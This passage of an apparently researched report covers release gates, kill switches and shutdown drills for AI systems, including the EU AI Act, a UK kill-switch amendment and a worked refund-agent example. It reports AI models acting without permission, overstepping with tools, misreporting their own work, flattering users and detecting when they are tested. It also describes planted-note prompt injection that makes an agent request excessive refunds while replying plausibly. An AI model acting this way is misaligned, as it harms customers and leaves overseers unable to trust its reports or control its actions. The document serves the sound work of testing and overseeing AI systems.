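The factor is also an average, and staff who can call two passengers a day will fall behind if one wrong policy page misleads twenty at once. Srivastava therefore wants the stress scenarios to include a breakdown of the monitoring.

### Who may stop the service, and who may restart it

Stopping a service should require less authority than starting it. At the airline, the engineer on call and the shift leader in the call centre can each restrict or halt the assistant at any hour, and tell the director afterwards. If they needed her permission first, waking her could take longer than the ten minutes allowed for a decision. The airline should also promise not to punish anyone who halts the service in good faith, because an employee who expects to be blamed for a false alarm will wait for more proof.

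Signals agreed in advance make the decision easier. Srivastava suggests defaults for several situations, as illustrations rather than tested rules. Adapted to the airline, with its own limit on wrong answers added, they might be:

| Signal | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The assistant shows a passenger somebody else's booking | Halt the service until a review is complete |
| A test shows that the booking system's access check has failed | Refer upward; halt the service if no other barrier exists |
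| Staff confirm the seventh wrong answer about bereavement fares in seven days | Send these questions to staff |
| The reply filter keeps stopping the same wrong promise | Fix the cause and retest |
| Reviewers can't keep up with the conversations they have to check | Refer upward and reduce traffic |

The last row matters because, as Srivastava puts it, "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal". If the backlog grows, the airline has less protection than it assumed in its risk statement, even if no one has found a new failure.

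Software can respond faster than people, but it also raises false alarms. A monitor that checks the service every minute runs 10,080 checks a week, so if each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, there will be about one a week. Staff would soon disconnect an automatic halt that shut the assistant down every week for no reason. The airline can automate measures that do little harm when triggered by mistake, such as a lower rate limit or a pause in refunds, and leave the full halt to people. An automatic halt still makes sense where a single event could do irreversible harm.

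The director, not the engineer on call or the head of digital services, decides whether to restart, because restarting is a new decision about risk. Before deciding, the director needs to know the cause and see an independent test of the repair. Where the harm could be severe or irreversible, Srivastava also requires the team to change its evaluation in response to the failure. If nobody has found the cause, the director can keep the affected function off and restart the rest.

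The airline should bring traffic back in steps. Starting with a small group limits the damage if the repair didn't work, and a gradual return also avoids the overload that slowed Google's recovery.

### Serving passengers in the meantime

Passengers still have questions when the assistant is off. At the claim's limit of 2,000 conversations a day and six minutes each, staff would need 200 hours to answer them, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Few call centres have that many people to spare. The airline could show policy pages for simple questions and keep its staff for passengers who are travelling to a funeral, have missed a connection or were already talking to the assistant when it was turned off. Staff need the transcripts of those interrupted conversations so that passengers don't have to repeat details such as a death.

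An earlier release is a better fallback if it doesn't have the fault. Erman and colleagues allow a service in a reduced mode to do less, automate less or use older information, but say it must never silently weaken safety, authorisation or audit controls. If the airline switches to a backup model during an outage and the reply filter doesn't work with that model, the assistant may seem to have recovered while it makes promises that the filter would have blocked.

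Some interruptions are unrelated to the airline's own service. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, and two British MPs described the measure in a debate on 16 June. One said that an export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was meant to deny access to everyone outside the United States, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. The other spoke of withdrawing access from foreign nationals, according to Westminster Brief's copy of the record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

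The difference matters to the supplier that has to carry out such an order. It can block requests by location, at least roughly, but it usually doesn't know its users' nationality, so it might have to suspend the model for everyone until it can check. On either account, a company in London could lose the model behind its service because of a foreign government's decision. A second supplier's model would keep the service running only if the airline has already tested it with the airline's own prompt, tools and filter.

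### What a drill has to show

When asked how they would stop the service, teams often say "we'd just turn it off". The person deciding whether the system goes live can then ask who last turned it off, on which release, and how long it took. If the only evidence is a diagram or a written procedure, nobody knows whether the shutdown works.

A useful drill begins with a failure that the people on duty don't expect. An organiser plants a wrong answer in a test account and starts the clock at that moment, since a clock that starts with the phone call to the engineer leaves out detection. The regular night shift should run the drill without help from the engineer who designed the switch. When they report that the service has stopped, the organiser checks several things:

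- whether any replies, tool calls or queued jobs continued after the halt
- whether the booking system rejects the revoked credentials
- whether online check-in and the rest of the website still work
- whether staff and the policy pages can handle the diverted passengers
- whether the restart brings back the right release and runs each waiting job only once

The measured time then goes into the risk estimate. If the estimate for the busy service was based on 30 minutes from fault to halt and the drill takes 75, the same fault would produce 300 harmful replies instead of 120. The person who accepted the risk then has to review it.

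Srivastava also wants tests with partial outages, heavy load and a broken monitor. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so the service can appear to have no problems. The team should switch the monitor off during a drill and see how long it takes anyone to notice.

Even a perfect record of drills is limited evidence that the response works reliably. In Srivastava's invented refund example, all 10 drills lead to action within the agreed time, but the lower end of the 95% interval for the success rate is only 69%. To show with 95% confidence that the response works at least 95% of the time, a team would need 59 successes in a row, or almost five years of monthly drills. The airline can automate the technical part of the drill and revoke a test account's access every day. The human part needs fewer but more realistic exercises, and a new one when the people on duty change.

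### Duties to stop under EU law

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. An airline's fare assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but the rules are a useful model.

Article 14 requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people who oversee it can override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state". For the rebooking agent, that would mean not leaving a passenger's rebooking half finished.

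Article 20 applies when a provider has reason to believe that a system on the market or in service doesn't meet the Act's requirements. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

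Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. "Reason to consider" is a lower standard than proof, so a deployer can't wait until its investigation ends to stop using the system.

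These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest. None of the three articles sets a time limit in minutes, requires a drill or specifies who may restart the system. A company could install a stop button that satisfies an inspector even if nobody on the night shift has permission to press it.

### Britain's argument over a national switch

Governments may also want the power to stop an AI system. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed such a power as new clause 12 of the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The text in Westminster Brief would allow regulations that give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such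 as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The clause would require data centre operators to prepare by installing the necessary equipment, keeping a secure channel to the minister and holding regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming operations. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days. If the government closed premises or turned systems off to enforce the rules, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

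Arguing for the clause in Hansard, the MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy says that Britain can't currently switch off dangerous systems and that AI developers are moving far faster than governments. She adds that the switches would cost very little compared with the losses from a major cyber-attack, and that the reports to Parliament and court review would keep ministers accountable. She compares AI with social media, which the government is now trying to regulate but which she thinks needed attention more than a decade ago.

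The clause apparently never came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three Commons votes on amendments that day and identifies two of them, on new clauses 13 and 14. The third seems to be the vote described in Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026), on sharing data with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial.

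In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the House of Lords, arguing that the government lacks a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling the power a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure. The Commons clause would have let the minister act only once a compromise existed.

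The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. It said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work and the bill's other protections for data centres. Officials were still considering targeted measures against the most serious risks. Arab48 reports that the rejection made the amendment less likely to become law but did not end its passage through Parliament.

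The government has a strong argument that a British switch could not control AI worldwide. The minister could not stop an attack on a British hospital from a data centre in Virginia, and critics of the proposal say that it would need wide adoption by the large technology companies, especially in the United States. But new clause 12 also covered a system in a British data centre that was damaging British networks, and the existence of other models abroad is no reason to leave that system running.

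Supporters find objections about delay and side effects harder to answer. Ministers can't order a shutdown until someone has traced the damage to a particular system, which took OpenAI a week after the Hugging Face attack had ended. Closing a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that use it, so the power to shut down a single AI system would be safer if the operator could isolate that system. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Arab48, thinks having shutdown switches is better than having none, but he would rather British politicians concentrate on persuading the United States to adopt rules that slow AI development.

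## The gate applied to one release

Srivastava follows one example, a customer-support agent that can start refunds, from application to decision. The example shows how his rules turn test results into a decision. He invented the agent and every count, so the example provides no evidence about how often real agents fail.

### The application

The agent answers questions about refund policy, reads the account of the signed-in customer, and can start a refund up to a set limit after someone has approved it. It may not refund more than the limit, open another customer's account, or call a tool in response to text in a retrieved document that looks like an instruction.

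The team makes four claims:

| Claim | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1. A note that the agent retrieves cannot override the refund policy | No violation tolerated |
| 2. A check on the server rejects refunds above the limit, whatever the model requests | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate of at most 0.10 |
| 3. No unauthorised refund goes through | No violation tolerated |
| 4. Replies and queries show account data only to the signed-in customer | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate of at most 0.10 |

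The team set the 0.10 threshold before testing, and only for a restricted pilot. For claims 2 and 4, the threshold applies to attempts that testers force, so it does not mean that one ticket in ten may go wrong.

Claim 4 is still too lenient. Srivastava rates the disclosure of another customer's data as irreversible and an unauthorised refund as partly reversible, yet he sets zero tolerance only for the refund. A company that copies the example should tolerate no disclosures either.

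### The tests, in order

Testers first planted instructions in notes that the agent would retrieve. In 3 of 20 scenarios, the agent called the refund tool with an amount above the limit. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 3.2% to 37.9%, but its width doesn't matter for claim 1, because a single violation is enough to refute the claim.

The invented rate of 15% is plausible. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, reports that attacks compromised an average of 15.4% of runs by one scoring method and 19.6% by another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition where success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. The competition counted every attempt by 464 participants of mixed skill, and most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. Because rates differed 17-fold between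 models, a company has to measure the rate for its own agent.

Testers who read only the replies could miss all three failures, because the agent can give the customer a plausible answer while requesting the excessive refund. *INFUSE* similarly found that GPT-5 often carried out planted instructions alongside the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so it would have scored well on a test that measured only task completion.

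The developers then forced 25 refund requests above the limit through a test version of the payment gateway, so that the result wouldn't depend on whether a note fooled the model. No refund went through, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was still above 0.10, whether two-sided (0.137) or one-sided (0.113). Also, nobody had tested how quickly the company would detect a failure. Claim 2 was therefore unresolved, and the agent had to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

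The team next added an independent authorisation service on the server. A reviewer from outside the build team forced 60 requests above the limit, and none went through. The upper bound fell to 0.060, which supports claim 2 for this build, gateway and period. The reviewer also forced 60 attempts to read other customers' accounts. All failed, which supports claim 4 with the same bound. The team cannot add the earlier 25 attempts to the 60 because the service changed in between.

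Even if one of the 60 refunds had gone through, the upper bound would have been 0.089 and claim 2 would still have passed. Sixty attempts also prove little if they are nearly identical, since a server that follows a fixed rule will treat them alike. Testers would learn more by splitting a refund in two, changing the currency or sending two copies of the same request at the same time. The example includes no details about how its attempts differed.

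### Why the first claim stays refuted

Since the repair, the server rejects excessive refund requests, but planted notes cause the agent to make them as easily as before.

The team can't expect to fix this in the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks developers may never be able to prevent such attacks completely, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit its actions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that a stricter prompt is not enough, because sophisticated attacks could still get past prompt-level defences.

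Leaving claim 1 marked as refuted also helps later teams. If someone gives the agent a voucher-issuing tool that the authorisation service doesn't cover, those teams can see from the record that a planted note could trigger it.

### Eight rules and one decision

Srivastava's rules, slightly shortened, apply to the agent as follows. "Serious harm" here includes any harm that nobody can reverse.

| Rule | What it requires | Result for the refund agent |
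|---|---|---|
| 1. Current authorisation | A named authoriser, a date and an expiry date | A named person authorises 30 days |
| 2. Triggers and monitoring | A list of events that end the authorisation, and a way to notice them | It ends after a completed refund above the limit, a failed drill, or a new version of the model, a tool or the authorisation service |
| 3. No refuted claims | For full release: no refuted material claim, evidence for every prohibition, and thresholds set before testing | Blocks full release |
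| 4. Unresolved does not mean safe | For full release: no unresolved claim linked to serious harm | Claim 4 needed its 60 clean attempts |
| 5. Bounded restrictions | Limits on scope, exposure, duration and users; if a claim linked to serious harm lacks support, also a proven control that blocks the harm | 5% of tickets for 30 days, plus two server checks |
| 6. Proven controls | Evidence that each control works, and limits on authority that don't depend on the model | 60 forced attempts against each check |
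| 7. Independence | For serious harm: evidence from outside the team, a separate authoriser, and specialist security and privacy assessments | Independent retests and a separate authoriser |
| 8. Stated remaining risk | An upper bound, or a statement that nobody can give one | At most 0.060 per forced refund; no estimate for harm from the refund policy itself |

Rule 3 prohibits full release, and rules 1, 2 and 5 set the terms of the pilot. The authoriser must not be the person responsible for the evaluation or the business.

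Srivastava attributes the block to claim 3, which is unresolved because nobody has observed refunds under production-like conditions. He makes wider release depend on that evidence and on the risk owner's approval. But rule 3 also forbids full release with a refuted material claim, and claim 1 is still refuted. If David C is right, there may never be a test that supports claim 1, in which case the agent can never be fully released under these rules.

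The company could replace claim 1 with one it can support, such as "a planted note cannot cause a payment above the limit". It should make the change openly and before it sees the pilot's results, for the same reason it sets thresholds before testing. *agent-risk* (2026), on assessing changes to AI agents, also recommends declaring the decision rule first.

### What the 5% limit leaves open

The 5% limit reduces the number of customers exposed to a fault, but it does not make any single planted note less likely to work, and an attacker can keep opening tickets. If the company assigns tickets to the agent at random, an attacker who opens 59 tickets has a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Assigning customers instead of tickets would help, because the attacker would then need new accounts to keep trying.

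One server check blocks refunds above the limit, and the other blocks access to other customers' data. On a strict reading, rule 5 doesn't require the refund check, because Srivastava does not class an excessive refund as serious harm. He includes it anyway, which is sensible because the planted notes still work.

Neither check stops a note requesting a refund just below the limit. In a simulated customer-service setting, *Insuring Every Action* (2026) found that a fixed cap reduced the average loss only from $302 to $287. That simulation also included an address change and an account deletion, which a refund cap cannot affect, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from small refunds. The invented agent relies on staff to approve refunds below its limit, and the example includes no test of how many bad refunds the staff stop.

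### Expected unauthorised refunds in the pilot

Srivastava gives no ticket volume or attack rate, so both are invented here. Suppose the company receives 40,000 tickets in thirty days, and in 1% of them the agent reads a planted note asking for a refund above the limit.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets in the pilot | 40,000 × 5% | 2,000 |
| Planted notes | 2,000 × 1% | 20 |
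| Requests above the limit | 20 × 15% | 3 |
| Refunds that get past the server check | 3 × 6.0% | 0.18 |

The company expects 0.18 refunds in the pilot, which means about a one-in-six chance of at least one. At full traffic, it would expect 3.6 refunds. Without the server check, it would expect 3 in the pilot and 60 at full traffic.

The figure of 0.18 combines a measured rate of 15% with an upper bound of 6.0%. If the company also uses the upper end of the interval for the planted notes (37.9%), the expected number of refunds rises to 0.45 and the chance of at least one rises to more than one in three.

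The calculation assumes that:

- real attackers write notes no better than the testers' 20, and don't improve them after a failure
- the server check works as well on their requests as on the forced ones
- staff approve every request that reaches them
- every note asks for more than the limit

The third assumption is pessimistic, but the others may be too optimistic. The attack rate is also a guess. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how common planted instructions are on web pages, but a support queue may differ a lot, because anyone who opens a ticket is writing to a service that can pay them.

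The last assumption matters most, since an attacker who knows the limit will ask for slightly less. If all 20 notes request amounts just under the limit and the agent obeys as often as before, 3 requests will reach the staff. Up to 3 unauthorised refunds could then go through, compared with 0.18 in the table. The number depends on how many the staff approve, which nobody has tested.

The pilot alone will not settle claim 3 either. If the agent makes three requests above the limit and the server rejects all three, the upper bound on the check's failure rate is still 71%. To settle the claim, the company would have to force many more such requests through the live payment gateway, using its own test accounts.

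### What happens when something changes

The example has four evidence records. Under the default rules for invalidating evidence, a prompt patch and a major model change have these effects:

| Evidence | Prompt patch | Major model change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of refunds above the limit | No effect | Invalid, so claim 2 becomes unresolved |
| Monitoring drill | No effect | Someone must review it |
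| Tests of access to other accounts | No effect | Someone must repeat them |
| Drill on detection speed | No effect | No effect |

A major model change also ends the pilot, because the authorisation lists any new model version as a trigger. Before restarting, the company should repeat the planted-note test too, even if the new model is generally more capable. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) found that fraud attacks on coding agents succeeded 25.0% of the time with GLM-5.1 and 67.9% with the newer GLM-5.3-Flash.

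Prompt changes are not on the company's list of triggers, so the evidence and the authorisation remain valid after a prompt patch, even if the new wording makes the agent obey 12 of 20 planted notes instead of 3. The server would still reject refunds above the limit, but staff would receive four times as many bad requests under the limit. The company should add prompt changes to the list, as the airline did.

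### The completed record

The published example names nobody, so the owners below are invented roles.

| Question | Answer | Evidence | Owner | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the team claim? | The server checks meet the 0.10 threshold for a pilot on 5% of tickets; claim 1 is refuted and claim 3 unresolved | Four claims, with thresholds set before testing | Product owner | Day 30 |
| Did the tests run on the service that will go live? | Partly: the refund tests used a test gateway | 20 planted notes; 60 forced attempts on each check | Independent reviewer | Day 30, or a new version of the model, a tool or the authorisation service |
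| Can an outsider match the evidence to the release? | Only with the version numbers, which the example omits | Four evidence records | Release manager | Review dates not given |
| What risk remains? | At most 0.060 per forced attempt on either check; unknown for smaller refunds and for harm from the policy itself | Independent retests; none for the unknowns | Risk owner | Day 30 |
| Who accepts it? | A named authoriser, for the restricted pilot only | Signed authorisation | Authoriser | Day 30, or any trigger |
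| Can operators stop the service? | Yes in 10 of 10 drills, but the time needed is not given | Drill records | Operations manager | Next weekly drill |

Several other answers are missing:

- The size of the refund limit, and whether staff can approve more. Srivastava's description of the agent suggests that they can, but his list of forbidden actions rules it out.
- The number of legitimate refunds that the new check blocks. The reviewer tested legitimate requests, but the example gives no results. *Insuring Every Action* counts wrongful refusals as losses because otherwise a system that blocks everything would look safest.
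- The amount of evidence that would settle claim 3.
- The findings of the security and privacy assessments required by rule 7.

The most important gap is the time needed to stop the service. The example doesn't state the time limit that its ten drills met, the success rate required or who may halt the agent. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, say an organisation can design and measure the speed of detection and the delay before a kill switch takes effect. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, an average of nearly $10 million a minute.

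The refund agent's daily limit should keep its losses far smaller, but the example doesn't give that amount either. Its report on attempted and completed refunds comes out only once a day, so an attacker could have almost 24 hours before anyone reads about the first attempt. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, which makes failed tool calls a useful early warning. The company could send an alert as soon as the server rejects a refund. It could then time the next drill from that alert until the agent stops, and the authoriser should have the result before signing.

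## Do release gates prevent failures

Nobody appears to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that compares how much harm was caused by AI systems that went through a release gate and by similar systems that didn't. Such a study would provide direct evidence of whether real release gates prevent harm.

It is hard to test whether release gates prevent failures, partly because a study would need thousands of releases. If 2% of releases without a gate harm users and a gate halves that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 releases with a gate and another 2,300 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies release that many AI systems, and those that do would have to release half of them without a gate and then publish their failures.

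Research on AI developers has mostly examined what they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%. But companies may do more or less than they write down, so these scores don't show which company's release gate works.

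The nearest evidence about results comes from ordinary software and from surgery.

### Change approval in software teams

DORA, a research programme now run by Google, surveys people who build software about their working methods and results. Forsgren, Humble and Kim describe its early findings in *Accelerate* (2018). Teams that needed approval from outside the team, such as from a manager or change board, released less often and took longer to get changes into use and to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Teams that relied on review by a colleague, or had no approval process at all, performed better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no measurable difference.

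DORA's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that respondents with a formal external approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that such a process was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends having a colleague review each change and using automated tests to catch faults early.

These results are a strong reason not to require a board to approve every prompt edit. A board usually sees only a description of the change. If it meets every two weeks, developers save up their changes, and a release with thirty changes is harder to repair than one with three.

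Still, the findings are correlations between survey answers, and a company may have introduced its change board because its software kept failing. DORA's failure measure also covers only changes that degrade a service and need a repair or a rollback. If the airline's assistant quoted wrong bereavement fares for a month and nobody rolled anything back, DORA would count no failure.

The surveys also don't distinguish between a distant manager's approval and an independent test. An outsider who tries to get a refund past the airline's server check learns something the developers may not know, while a manager who reads the developers' summary of the check probably doesn't. DORA's results therefore apply best to routine changes in code and configuration. They provide little evidence about a first launch, when the airline has to decide whether to expose passengers to the assistant.

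### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. Between the 3,733 patients studied before the checklist was introduced and the 3,955 studied after, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

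Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared over 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, some from the three months before adoption and the rest from the three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain both differences.

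Researchers have offered several explanations:

- **Ontario's teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the work.** Lucian Leape, in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study, thought this was the likely reason. Hospitals reported using the checklist in more than nine operations out of ten, but they were reporting on themselves.
- **The eight hospitals had more help.** They had local leaders for the project, training and feedback on their results. Many Ontario hospitals had to adopt the checklist with much less support.
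- **Ontario had fewer deaths to prevent.** In the earlier study's four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be chance.
- **The first study may have overstated the effect.** It had no control group, and staff may have taken more care because they knew that researchers were watching.

The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. The checklist may have reduced deaths in Ontario by up to about 20%, but the results there rule out anything close to the halving found in the first study.

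In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked, including timely antibiotics, rose from 34% to 57%. The checklist prompted staff to do things that already worked, and a gate can do the same when a question such as "can you switch it off?" prompts a team to try the switch. But nobody has a remedy for false answers as dependable as antibiotics are against infection, so a good list of questions may help the airline less than it helps a surgeon.

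A completed form is poor evidence that anyone did the check. If a government or head office makes release gates compulsory and counts the forms, teams will probably submit them whether or not they have done the checks.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a release gate let a bad update through. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users too much and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. This behaviour, called sycophancy, can be dangerous for someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking their medication.

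OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the launch:

| Evidence | What it suggested | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | The update was generally good, including in its behaviour | No deployment test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They liked the update | Whether the replies they liked were good for them |
| Safety evaluations | No reason to block the launch | They looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
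| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model was "slightly off" | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |

OpenAI launched because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The expert testers were right to have doubts, but nobody could quantify them.

The two favourable signals were also less independent than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user trial counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

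The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even five days included a lot of conversations.

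OpenAI changed its process so that behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and planned an optional early trial for some releases. It also promised to publish known limitations with smaller updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

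A tester's unexplained doubt should delay a launch until somebody has turned it into a test, rather than block the launch outright. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they have some doubt about every update, a rule that doubts block launches would block every launch. For GPT-4o, testers could have described a bad plan to the old and new versions and counted how often each one praised it.

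### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The decision was partly because of deception, one of the problems OpenAI had promised to treat as grounds for blocking a launch.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview that appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that never gives up is also more likely to go too far.

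CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Jain that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither report describes the bar or gives the model's scores or the number of tests. Neither names anyone who made the decision, which Mint attributes to "the company". OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the final word on accepting risk, but the reports don't show whether he used that authority here.

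The refusal is more credible because OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new models. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response. He expects some people to call the decision a publicity stunt, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

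Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it. He argues that a company with a strong financial reason to release can't be relied on to refuse every time, and that a competitor may not refuse at all. He wants governments to assess models before release. One good refusal does little to weaken his argument, because outsiders can't see the cases where OpenAI came close to the bar and launched anyway.

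The next model makes the missing scores more important. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts that nearly two months after the company dropped the earlier version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

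That sounds similar to one of the two reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The new model's fault may be much milder, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept it. But without the earlier scores and the release standard, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the standard. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested, which makes both good and bad results harder to trust.

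The decision on GPT-6.1 shows that a commercial release gate can block a model. Nobody can show how much harm this prevented, because no customer used the model.

### How gates fail, and how to tell

A release gate can come too late to prevent harm. Mint notes that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that were never meant for release, so a gate before public launch could not have stopped them. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the company had suitable safeguards but used them only after the gate. Harm from systems with no release record is a sign of this problem. An organisation that finds such harm should also put a gate before the first internal use with real tools or network access.

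Other gates would approve anything. A record of 60 approvals and no refusals doesn't prove this, since good teams fix their systems before they apply. An organisation can check by submitting release files, each with a serious planted fault, such as test results from the wrong version. If reviewers catch such faults half the time, they have only about a 3% chance of missing five in a row, so five straight misses are strong evidence that the reviewers aren't really reading the files.

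A **threshold that moves after the results** leaves traces in the dates and the scores. If the limit is 10% and most releases pass with 9.8% or 9.9%, somebody is probably adjusting the test or the limit. When a limit is vague, nobody can show that it moved. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. If companies published a log of changes with reasons, outsiders could tell sensible revisions from weakened commitments.

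Sometimes an organisation decides to release **because of the deadline**, before reviewers have weighed the evidence. For example, marketing has already announced the date, and the last test report arrives an hour before the meeting. The organisation can check for this by comparing the refusal rate in the final week before a public launch date with the rate at other times. If reviewers refuse one release in five in ordinary weeks and none of thirty in the final weeks, luck is an unlikely explanation (at the ordinary rate, the chance of no refusals is about 0.1%). Teams might prepare better for big launches, but then their test results should be better too.

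**Waivers become permanent** because each renewal is a small decision. If a director renews a thirty-day waiver nine times out of ten, it will last 300 days on average. This is easier to see when waivers are listed by the date of first approval rather than by expiry date. The US federal rule is stricter on paper, since an agency must obtain a waiver or stop. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that agencies must also publish inventories of the AI they use. The article analyses the rules and has no data on whether agencies follow them.

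A gate can also stop applying to a system without a waiver, because the rules change. The 2024 version of the US rules listed AI for protecting elections, and many uses in education, among the uses presumed to need the extra safeguards. The 2025 version removed them from the list. Such a system may still meet the general definition of high-impact AI, but somebody now has to argue that it does.

The last failure occurs when the number of changes grows faster than the time available to review them. A reviewer with 36 hours a week can spend three hours on each of 12 changes. If developers start using AI to write code and submit 30 changes a week, each gets 72 minutes. The gate looks the same from outside, but reviewers ask fewer questions and approve more files at the first reading. The organisation should therefore track the time per review, the number of faults found per change and the number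 of approvals.

If the reviewer insists on three hours for each change, the queue grows instead. Under a standard queueing model, with changes arriving at random and reviews varying in length, each change waits 12 working hours on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. At 95% the average wait is 57 hours, so even a little spare capacity shortens the wait considerably.

### What gates cost

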